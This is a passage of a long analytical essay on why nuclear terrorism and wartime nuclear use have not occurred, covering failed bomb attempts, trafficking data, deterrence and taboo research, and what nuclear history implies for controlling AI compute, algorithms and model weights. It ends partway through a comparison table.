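Suppose that serious attempts to get a bomb are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is at least 5% only if *p* is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is the 95% upper bound on *p*.

| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
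|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Two failures are therefore compatible with any chance of success from zero to an upper bound of about 78%. Few people would put the true figure near that bound. Both groups were still far from a weapon when they stopped, which is the reason to think the chance was much lower, and a count of failures leaves that out.

The assumptions behind the formula are also doubtful. Aum and al-Qaeda had different skills, goals and hiding places, so their chances of success probably differed. Attempts are not fully independent, because a later group can learn from an earlier one and governments can tighten security after a scare. The number of attempts is uncertain, and any secret failures would lower the bound. A secret success would make the bound meaningless.

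### Guarded material and the trafficking record

Both groups had money, but neither is known to have obtained fissile material. This suggests the material was hard to get even in the 1990s, when security in Russia was poor. RAND concludes that Russian officials were less corrupt, and Russian material better protected, than many Western analysts had claimed. Russian officials may also have suspected that Aum was working for a foreign intelligence service.

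There is a lot of fissile material to guard. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. One bomb needs less than 0.01% of that total. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), 22 countries hold such material in weapons programmes or civilian stocks. The article credits the Nuclear Security Summits, meetings of national leaders that began in 2010, with several improvements, including more money for the IAEA's security work.

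The main public record of losses is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) lists 4,626 incidents reported from 1993 through 2025. The IAEA considers 359 of them, or nearly 8%, likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, and lacks the information to judge the motive in another 24%. Only 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the items lost or stolen were radioactive sources from industry, medicine or materials testing, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon involved grams, but a few involved kilograms, the latest in 1994.

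The yearly totals are a poor guide to the danger. They rose from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the increase to retrospective reporting (Nuclear News, *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*, 2026). Only 34 states reported anything in 2025. Of the 2024 incidents, just three were likely to involve trafficking or malicious use (IAEA, 2025).

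The IAEA's database leaves out thefts that nobody noticed or that governments chose not to report, and the agency does not know how many sales have succeeded. Most of the traffickers in its records were opportunists with few resources or skills, but competent smugglers are less likely to be caught and recorded. No kilogram seizures have been recorded since 1994, which could mean that large thefts stopped or that the police missed them.

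In the 1970s, two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa, in what was then Zaire. One turned up in 1998, when Italian police posed as agents for Middle Eastern buyers and caught a smuggling ring that wanted about $12.6 million for it. RAND found no account of what had happened to the other. The rods contained small amounts of low-enriched uranium that would have been extremely difficult to use in a weapon. The case shows that security at the reactor was weak, but also that the black market involved sellers asking high prices for material of little use in a bomb, and buyers who were undercover police.

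### The difficulty of the work

A group that obtained the material would still have to turn it into a weapon. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment only had to design one, and did not have to hide from the police. RAND points out that every successful weapons programme has relied on a team of specialists. Al-Qaeda is known to have consulted only a few scientists, and a British defence official told RAND's researchers that the group "had too many projects running simultaneously".

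Neither group got fissile material, so their histories don't show whether either could have built a bomb with it. Al-Qaeda's faulty designs suggest that it would have struggled, although it might have recruited better people once it had material for them to work with. Guarded material and technical difficulty also reinforce each other, because sellers can more easily cheat a group with little expertise.

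Mueller argues in a chapter for the Cato Institute that a group would have to clear a long series of hurdles. It would have to bribe insiders and middlemen, for example, and any of them could betray it or sell it something useless. The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so with ten hurdles and a 50% chance at each, a group would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80% chance at each, it would succeed about 11% of the time. The overall chance is therefore lower than the chance at any one step, but how much lower depends on numbers that nobody knows. The hurdles are also linked, because a group capable enough to clear one is more likely to clear the next.

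### What guards do that secrecy cannot

Guards, locks and accounting keep fissile material away from a group however much its members know about bombs. This barrier may be nearly complete for a group, though it is only partial for a state. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* likewise argues that a group can get a weapon only through a state's deliberate act or negligence.

Secrecy about design matters only once a group has fissile material, or a real prospect of getting it. It may hinder a terrorist group more than a state, because a group has fewer experts to work out what is kept secret. Al-Qaeda's poor designs are some evidence for this. But al-Qaeda's main obstacle was its lack of material, so better designs alone would not have given it a bomb.

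Secrecy about where material is and how it moves is more useful, because it directly helps guards protect the material. A government can keep delivery schedules secret without classifying any physics. In 2000 Japanese police found that Aum's successor organisation had collected detailed information on the routes and procedures for transporting nuclear fuel in Japan. A spokesman said the group only wanted to know how to respond to accidents. Transport is a weak point more generally. Almost 55% of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts in the IAEA's database took place during authorised transport, although most of the stolen items were not bomb material.

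### Few groups want it, and states will not give it away

Many groups have used terrorism, but only a few are known to have made a serious effort to get the bomb. Mueller thinks that the others either had little desire for one or looked briefly at the possible routes and decided the effort was unlikely to succeed. Conventional attacks are cheaper and more reliable. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 with hijacked airliners.

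Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted a nuclear weapon, so low demand cannot fully explain why they failed. But demand depends partly on how hard a weapon is to get. Aum turned to sarin because it could not get a nuclear weapon before Asahara's deadline, and better-guarded material may have discouraged other groups from trying. Historians have no list of such groups, just as they have no list of the state programmes that never began.

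A group could avoid most of these obstacles if a friendly government gave it a bomb. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that this would be as suicidal for the government as attacking directly. A leader would gain from using terrorists only if the attack could not be traced back to the government. Investigators have identified the group behind 73% of past high-casualty terrorist attacks, and behind 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. Once they knew the group, they could narrow its possible sponsors to a short list. By Lieber and Press's count in 2013, Pakistan was the only state that both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

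The attribution figures come from conventional attacks, and there is no nuclear case to test them against. But a nuclear attack would prompt a far larger investigation. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press rely more on intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies than on nuclear forensics, which tries to trace a bomb's material to its source. They accept that forensics has gaps. The list of suspects has probably grown since they wrote, because Iran, which sponsors the Lebanese group Hezbollah, has produced highly enriched uranium. That makes tracing harder, though two or three suspects are still few.

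The argument covers only deliberate transfers by a government. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) objects that the danger of nuclear terrorism remains even if such a transfer is unlikely. Thieves and corrupt insiders do not expect their country to be held responsible for what they do, and the Khan network showed that a senior official could sell nuclear technology through private dealers. Deterrence can still give governments a reason to guard their nuclear material if they fear blame for a bomb made from it.

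### How serious is the danger?

Experts' estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack have ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, has long been near the top of that range. His book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) presents an attack as inevitable unless governments changed course, but preventable if they secured weapons and material. He judged an attack on the United States within a decade more likely than not. Allison (2018), an article of the same name, put the odds for the decade from 2015 at better than even. Matthew Bunn also considers the danger serious and has pressed for tighter control of warheads and fissile material since at least 2000. But he agrees with the sceptics about deliberate transfers. Mueller quotes him as saying that a dictator who wants to keep power is "highly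 unlikely to take the immense risk".

Mueller thinks the danger is greatly exaggerated. In a reply published by the Belfer Center, Allison says Mueller argues that terrorists' nuclear intent and capability are overstated, that their chance of getting a bomb is "vanishingly small", and that the obsession with nuclear terrorism has led to harmful policies. Mueller cites failed predictions, including Allison's and one by the physicist Richard Garwin, who in 2007 put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city within ten years at 87%.

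The failed predictions count against Allison, but not decisively. If the chance of an attack was 50% in each of two decades, there was a 25% chance of no attack in either. Someone who initially considered Allison's figure and a 1% chance per decade equally likely should now give Allison's figure a probability of about 20%.

Allison can also reply that his 2004 warning assumed governments would not change course, and they did. In his 2018 article he asks whether the world was lucky or had lowered the risk. Part of the change may have been weaker demand for a bomb. He told an audience at the 9/11 Memorial & Museum (2018) that military action had largely destroyed the group most determined to outdo the attacks of 2001. But he made his better-than-even forecast after most of these changes, so they do not excuse its failure. The 2004 warning is also hard to test because it was conditional. An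 attack would have confirmed it, and the absence of one can be credited to policy.

The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins takes a position between the two. According to *Terror In Extremis*, The National Interest's review of his 2008 book, he considers the threat real and worth reducing, but less likely to materialize than expert estimates suggest. He also thinks such estimates themselves spread terror.

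The practical disagreement is mostly about measures as drastic as war. Mueller attributes much of the case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq to fear of nuclear weapons in the wrong hands, and the war that followed killed well over 100,000 people. Lieber and Press likewise argue that the fear of Iran giving terrorists a bomb did not justify attacking it. Neither argument applies to guarding and accounting for fissile material, which costs far less than a war and could be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack is small.

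## What two wartime uses show about control

Secrecy and export controls, like guards and locks on fissile material, can keep the means of making a bomb from those who lack one, but they do not restrain a government that already has one. They therefore cannot directly explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Keeping launch codes secret can prevent an unauthorised launch, but it does not stop the leader who controls the codes. Secrecy about how to build the bomb could have helped prevent such use only indirectly, by reducing the number of governments able to use it.

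The two wartime uses show that limiting the number of nuclear states is not enough to prevent nuclear attacks. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and estimates of the dead range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Only one state had the bomb, the design was still secret, and Japan could not retaliate in kind. If secrecy helped to prolong the American monopoly, it prolonged the only situation in which a state has used nuclear weapons in war. However, a monopoly does not make their use inevitable. The United States made no more nuclear attacks in the four years before the first Soviet test, although it was not fighting a major war in those years.

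### Would more nuclear-armed states mean more danger?

A defender of the controls can answer that each new nuclear-armed state might fight each existing one. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine states make 36 pairs, while 25 states, the top of the range Kennedy imagined, would make 300. If every pair carried the same risk of nuclear war, holding the number of states at nine instead of 25 would have cut the total risk by 88%.

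Pairs are a crude measure, however, because the risk varies greatly from one pair to another. Britain and France make one pair and India and Pakistan another, but only India and Pakistan have fought each other since getting the bomb. If Sweden, Canada and Switzerland had built the bomb, as all three could have, they would have added many harmless pairs. Counting pairs also leaves out nuclear attacks on states without nuclear weapons, the only kind that has happened. There were no pairs in August 1945. The danger can also change while the count stays the same. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, said in AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn* (2026) that nuclear risks were rising even though there were fewer warheads. The number of nuclear-armed states, and therefore of pairs, had not changed since 2006.

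Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, denied that the world necessarily becomes more dangerous as more states get nuclear weapons. In a 1981 paper subtitled "More May Be Better", he argued that leaders risk conventional wars because they can hope to win with few losses. They lose that hope if some of the attacked country's nuclear bombs would survive a first strike. Waltz therefore expected a slow spread of the bomb to make governments more careful.

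Scott Sagan, who proposed the three models of why states want the bomb, answered Waltz in a book they first published together in 1995. Waltz reasoned about what a cautious government would do, but Sagan looked at the military organisations that handle the weapons. He argued that officers may favour attacking before an enemy's arsenal is ready, that military routines can produce accidents, and that new nuclear states may lack firm civilian control over their armed forces. He also argued that these organisations learn poorly from near-accidents, partly because they conceal them. Secrecy inside a nuclear-armed state can therefore make the use of a weapon more likely.

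India and Pakistan have provided the main test since both exploded nuclear devices in 1998. They fought a limited war the following year in the Kargil district of Kashmir. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries exchanged missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on 10 May. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* calls this their most serious conflict of the century, in which each attacked far across the other's border. Haggag said in SIPRI's announcement of its 2026 yearbook that such events were "challenging nuclear deterrence logic".

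Waltz's supporters can reply that the fighting stopped within four days and that neither side used a nuclear weapon. But either side could have made a mistake in that time. Lawfare's *Navigating Crises With a Lower Bar to Nuclear War* points to tactical nuclear weapons, which troops can use on the battlefield, and to Pakistan's reported strategy of using nuclear weapons first. *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (Park, 2026) examines the fighting as one of three conflicts in 2025 that suggest nuclear-armed or nuclear-backed states have become more willing to fight conventional wars.

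The conflict is therefore evidence against the idea that nuclear-armed states do not fight each other, but not against the narrower claim that they keep their wars limited. If Waltz is right, secrecy and export controls did little for peace by keeping the number of nuclear-armed states low. Sagan's view implies that they helped, but nobody has measured how much.

### Deterrence

Deterrence is the most common direct explanation for non-use. A government that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, the Washington think tank Defense Priorities argues that nuclear war is always possible, but the terror it inspires makes it very unlikely. This fits the behaviour of the United States and the Soviet Union, which armed opposite sides in many wars but avoided fighting each other openly.

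Deterrence is a weaker explanation for restraint towards enemies that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without victory. None of their opponents had a bomb when the fighting began. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete". Deterrence could still explain American restraint in Korea and Vietnam, because the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and supported both North Korea and North Vietnam, so American leaders could not ignore how it might react. This explanation is weaker for the Gulf War of 1991, because no nuclear power was likely to defend Iraq. But the United States won that war easily with conventional weapons, so it gave up little by not using nuclear ones.

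Russia's war in Ukraine raises the same difficulty. Since the invasion of February 2022, President Vladimir Putin has used nuclear threats to discourage American and European support for Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. A Carnegie Endowment paper from January 2026 points out that not all such threats are serious. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (Chyba, 2025) noted that Russia had still neither conquered Ukraine nor used nuclear weapons.

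Russia may have held back from using nuclear weapons because it feared a Western response. In September 2022 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly warned of "catastrophic consequences" if it used one. Russia may also have seen little military gain, or worried about China, which spoke out that November against the use of nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most. None of them depends on keeping weapons information secret, because Russia already has the world's largest arsenal.

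### A taboo or a tradition

In 1945, many people expected states to use nuclear weapons again, according to Watson Institute's *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?* (2018). Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist at Brown University, attributes much of the restraint since then to a taboo, a shared belief that using such a weapon is wrong in itself. In a 2007 book, she examined four wars in which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. She concludes that the taboo took hold after the war with Japan and repeatedly dissuaded leaders from using them.

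T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, calls the restraint on using nuclear weapons a tradition of non-use rather than a taboo. In his account, leaders hold back largely because using the bomb would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. Such a tradition can restrain a government without making nuclear use unthinkable, and leaders may break it when the stakes are high enough. Several nuclear-armed states still reserve the right to strike first, which fits Paul's description better than a strict taboo.

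A third view explains non-use by self-interest rather than moral belief. Tannenwald acknowledged in 2005 that theorists who explain behaviour this way can easily accommodate a convention of non-use. The weapons are uniquely destructive, no defence against them works, and the strongest states gain if nobody uses them. Documents from a particular crisis rarely show whether morality or self-interest prevented use, because a president who called the bomb immoral may also have thought it useless. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a study of the logics of non-use, describes the body of evidence as impressive but criticises much of the recent research as theoretically flawed.

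The source of the restraint affects how long it is likely to last. Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, compare the taboo with the earlier norm against strategic bombing, which broke down during the Second World War. By August 1945 American aircraft had burned much of Tokyo and dozens of other Japanese cities. They conclude that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. It may also be weaker in some countries. According to CNDP India's *Does the Nuclear Taboo Constrain India and Pakistan?*, Tannenwald herself considers it weak in Pakistan, partly because Pakistanis see the bomb as their ultimate defence against India. If so, deterrence or the brevity of the fighting probably explains more of Pakistan's restraint in May 2025 than the taboo does.

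### Testing the taboo with surveys

If the taboo were strong, most people would reject a nuclear strike even when it offered a military advantage. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this in *Atomic Aversion* by showing Americans an invented news story. In the story, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90% chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%. Those who opposed using nuclear weapons mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

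*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) recreated President Truman's 1945 choice in a July 2015 survey. A representative sample of Americans read that Iran had attacked a US warship and that a ground invasion to end the war would kill 20,000 American soldiers. Different groups read about different alternatives to the invasion. The figures for the strikes that would kill 100,000 people come from the researchers' summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and the figure for the larger strike comes from The Journalist's Resource, which reports a sample of 780 adults.

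| Alternative to the ground invasion | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 Iranian civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear strike killing 2 million Iranian civilians | 48% |
| Conventional strike killing 100,000 Iranian civilians | 67% |

Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that about 60% of respondents would have approved of the largest strike, which would kill 2 million civilians, although a small majority would rather have continued the ground war. By contrast, it reports that approval of the 1945 bombings in ordinary polls fell from 85% at the time to 46% in 2015. People may condemn the original decision and still make a similar one when they have to weigh civilian deaths against the lives of American soldiers in a survey.

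The two strikes would have killed the same number of civilians, so the gap between 67% and 56% suggests that some respondents objected to nuclear weapons in particular. But the gap is small for something scholars call a taboo.

The most serious objection is that the experiment forced people to choose between an invasion and an attack on a city. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated part of it but also let people answer in their own words. According to UMass Amherst, most then rejected both options in favour of negotiation, withdrawal or air strikes on military targets. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents who were first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike. When Sagan and Valentino themselves offered a diplomatic settlement, about as many people chose it as chose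 the smaller nuclear strike.

Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen add in *Breaking Bad?* that such surveys can change the attitudes they measure. People who had just read the Iran story were much more likely to say that bombing civilians was legal than people asked before reading it. But a real president might also receive a short list of bad options, so the forced choice isn't necessarily less realistic than the open question.

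The experiment *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) put a similar story to 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the story gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when it gave 40,000. Overall, about 70% of choices were for the ground war. Support at 40,000 deaths was still lower than the 56% that Sagan and Valentino found at 20,000, but the later participants were paid online volunteers, so the difference may come from the sample.

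Support also depended on the options people were given. When the researchers offered only a nuclear strike killing 2 million, 27.6% supported a nuclear attack. When they then gave the same people the added option of a strike killing 100,000, support rose to 40%. If people held an absolute prohibition on nuclear use, adding an option would not have changed their support so much.

These experiments are good evidence that American public opinion would not reliably prevent nuclear use. They are weaker evidence about the leaders who would decide, whom Tannenwald studied. The scenarios also leave out deterrence. An article in Lawfare reports similar experiments in the United States and India, in which 37% to 54% of people supported nuclear strikes even by foreign countries, but cautions that none of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons. People with only a weak aversion to the bomb might still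 oppose a strike that would bring retaliation on their own cities.

### Luck

Some crises might have ended in nuclear use if a few people had acted differently. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. According to one member of the crew, the exhausted captain ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles.

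Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials have neglected luck and that, when a crisis ends well, they infer that governments had it under control. Tannenwald also accepts that luck played some part. An optimist can reply that Arkhipov and Petrov were safeguards, because armed forces put experienced people in such posts to catch errors. But Petrov was unsure of his judgement, and another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on.

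Nobody can say how close either case came to a nuclear explosion. The crew's accounts of what happened aboard B-59 differ, and the story became widely known only in 2002. Governments classify such incidents, so the public list is probably incomplete. This secrecy makes it harder to find out how much of the record was due to luck.

### What 81 quiet years can prove

The upper-bound formula used earlier for two failed terrorist efforts also applies here, with years in place of attempts. If each year since August 1945 has had the same independent chance of nuclear use in war, 81 years without any use put the 95% upper bound on that annual chance at about 3.6%.

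| Constant yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of use in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 2% | 19% | 64% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 84% |

A yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.1% would both quite often produce the history we have seen, but they imply very different futures. The table also shows how little we can learn from the record about any single policy. Suppose that secrecy had halved the risk from 2% to 1% by limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. Eighty-one years without a wartime use are only about 2.3 times as likely at the lower risk, so they are weak evidence that the policy had even this large effect. They are equally weak evidence that anything else, including the taboo, halved the risk.

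The real risk has certainly varied, and was presumably much higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in the mid-1990s. The 3.6% is therefore roughly a bound on the average over the whole period, and the risk today could be higher or lower. The record also has a selection effect, because a war that killed nearly everyone would have left nobody to study it. This weakens the evidence only a little, since most forms of nuclear use would have left plenty of survivors.

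### An unused weapon may be less worth having

Non-use may also have limited the spread of the bomb, whereas the case for secrecy requires that limited spread led to non-use. A government that never expects to use a weapon has less reason to pay for one. If the United States had won the Korean War with a few nuclear bombs, other governments would have learned that such bombs win wars, and more of them might have built their own. If non-use did limit the spread, the small number of nuclear-armed states is partly a result of restraint, and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 does not show that the small number caused the restraint.

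However, the effect on demand depends on why nobody uses the weapons. Demand should fall if governments think a taboo forbids their use, because the bomb then looks like an expensive symbol. But if governments think deterrence has kept the peace, the bomb looks like good protection and demand should rise. A threat can also be useful without being carried out. Western governments have sent Ukraine weapons but not troops to fight, at least partly because they fear escalation with Russia.

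Recent wars have given governments reasons both to believe and to doubt that nuclear weapons prevent attack. Kritik Bakis points out that Ukraine has hit targets connected with Russia's nuclear forces and that Iran has fired missiles and drones at Israeli cities, so nuclear weapons did not protect Russia or Israel from conventional attack. Yet SIPRI reports that influential people, including some world leaders, are promoting the bomb as a guarantee against attack. Graham Allison's remark that the United States would not have attacked a nuclear-armed Iran rests on the same belief. The attacks on Russia and Israel weaken the case for it, but neither Ukraine nor Iran could have occupied its enemy's country, and occupation is the danger a frightened government would most want the bomb to prevent.

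## How the nuclear record is used in arguments about controlling AI

Arguments about controlling AI mostly concern compute, algorithms and model weights. Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model. Model weights are the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. Writers who want governments to restrict these three often cite the nuclear record, as do writers who expect such restrictions to fail.

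Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them by subject: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She does not count the works in each group, but her citations give a rough idea of which lessons are popular. She cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model, five that rely on controlling physical inputs such as chips, and only three in her discussion of secrecy. Two of those three are sceptical of secrecy, and the third is Grace's study of Szilard.

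Hatz left out works that made no recommendation for AI or engaged too little with a nuclear case, so her sample is not a poll of expert opinion and probably under-represents writers who simply reject the comparison. Her main finding is that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious proposals. But a writer who claims that a control will work for AI because it worked for nuclear weapons needs to show that the causes of its success are also present in AI.

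### Guarding AI as governments guarded the bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that American laboratories should keep their model weights and algorithms strictly secret from China. He argues this because he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to decide military competition between states. He estimates that unpublished algorithms could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more compute, while American chip controls perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories. By these figures, secrecy matters more than export controls, the reverse of Wellerstein's ranking for the bomb.

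The security measures Aschenbrenner proposes resemble those of a weapons programme. Data centres would have no outside connection and as much protection as a secure military base, and the government would vet and monitor researchers. He thinks algorithmic secrets can be protected because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour. He doubts that companies could protect model weights from China without the government's help, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that reached a similar conclusion.

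His main nuclear example is the graphite measurement that Fermi withheld in 1940. He writes that Germany's resulting choice of heavy water "ultimately doomed" its weapons effort. But the simulation by Park, Herzele and Koeth suggests that German graphite was too impure to use anyway, so the example is much weaker than he makes it out to be.

Aschenbrenner's case is stronger if secrecy only has to delay rivals. He wants the United States to have a lead of one or two years so that it has time to make advanced AI safe. Spying is commonly estimated to have saved the Soviet Union the same amount of time. That delay would have mattered little for the bomb, because Stalin was not going to cancel his programme. It could matter far more for AI if progress speeds up sharply once AI systems do the research, as Aschenbrenner expects. His case therefore depends more on that forecast than on the nuclear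 record. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that describing AI as a contest for national security makes the dangerous world he fears more likely.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) aim their controls at terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think keeping AI secrets from a superpower is implausible. Trying would take years and drive away foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. To restrain rival powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage, which they compare to mutual assured destruction. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor is a closer precedent, and it made Iraqi scientists more eager to build a bomb.

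One proposal for countering terrorists and pariah states is to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips against the records, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped obsolete ones. Manufacturers can also program chips, unlike uranium, to report their location or to stop working without regular authorisation. Developers would protect their models' weights, and governments would agree to ban the release of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

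Hendrycks and colleagues write that export controls have helped make disasters with weapons of mass destruction rare, but they do not separate the effect of the controls from that of other causes. The nuclear record offers some support for denying materials to terrorists, since neither Aum Shinrikyo nor al-Qaeda is known to have obtained fissile material. However, guards and accounting at the sites that held the material probably did more to stop them than export controls did.

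### Writers who draw other lessons

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, draws on the success of Soviet spying in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He guesses that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. A laboratory that planned to leave safety work until just before it finished building powerful AI would then have almost no lead left for it, so Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of development. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, partly because many scientists and students sympathised with communism, but suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak secrets today.

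Ord and Aschenbrenner disagree mainly about how to respond to leaks. Both expect secrets to leak by default, but Ord plans for the leaks, whereas Aschenbrenner would accept slower research to prevent them.

Ord also describes how secrecy can give information away. Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. For the second printing of the Smyth Report, officials cut a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned that the problem was important. But publication did not always spread knowledge quickly. The Soviets noticed the American paper on the first step towards plutonium only three years after it appeared.

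In Ord's view, one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Governments hesitate to spend a fortune on something that may never work, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. An AI company removes the same doubt whenever it releases a product, because competitors can see from a working model what is possible, even if the company keeps its methods secret.

The historian Waqar Zaidi and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe examined the attempts from 1944 to 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. It would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. Its American forerunner, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, reflected Robert Oppenheimer's belief that control had to rest on something other than secrecy. Wellerstein, quoted by Los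 Alamos National Laboratory, explains that the report concentrated on uranium because without it "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb".

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude that secrecy is likely to play an important and "perhaps harmful" role in efforts to control powerful technology internationally. According to Hatz, they think it can badly damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation needs. States could not easily check an agreement to limit AI projects that each of them was hiding. But secrecy was only one reason the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz also lists Cold War tension, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty. More openness might not have saved the plan, as Robichaud's article in Asterisk quotes Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, as certain that Stalin would never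 have given up his own bomb.

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND draw a different lesson. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance, so the RAND team warns that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (June 2026), Signore Galilei infers that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Galilei is unsure which lessons matter most, but the history after 1946 fits this one. Governments did create the IAEA in 1957, and it had far less power than the body proposed in the Baruch Plan.

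Robichaud also favours gradual measures. He advises against despair over weak early rules, because nuclear rules took three decades and several shocks to become strong. He thinks compute is the most likely choke point for AI, since outsiders can find large server clusters, though they cannot easily tell what the clusters are doing. He considers norms equally important, because many leaders who could have built a bomb chose not to. But he acknowledges that the nuclear taboo arose after Hiroshima had shown the harm. AI has had no comparable event, and most of its uses are civilian.

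Other writers reject the nuclear framework altogether. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no scarce input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. It adds that AI's value rises gradually with performance, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a state's position. It recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which manage technologies that many countries already have.

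Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that chips resemble fissile material but would focus on restricting behaviour. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and an American-Soviet agreement that restricted dangerous manoeuvres at sea but not the ships themselves. Such agreements are more like the restraint on using nuclear weapons than the effort to limit their spread.

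### The causes compared

Much of this disagreement is about which nuclear causes also operate in AI.

| Cause in the nuclear record | Counterpart in AI | Present in AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material: every bomb needs it, and it is hard to make | Advanced chips are also hard to make, but companies sell them for ordinary uses, and a given task needs fewer of them as methods improve | Weaker |
| Secret weapon designs: a design did not supply the material, so secrecy gave limited protection | Better algorithms get more out of every chip, so a secret is worth more, but staff can carry it to a rival | Present, and possibly stronger |
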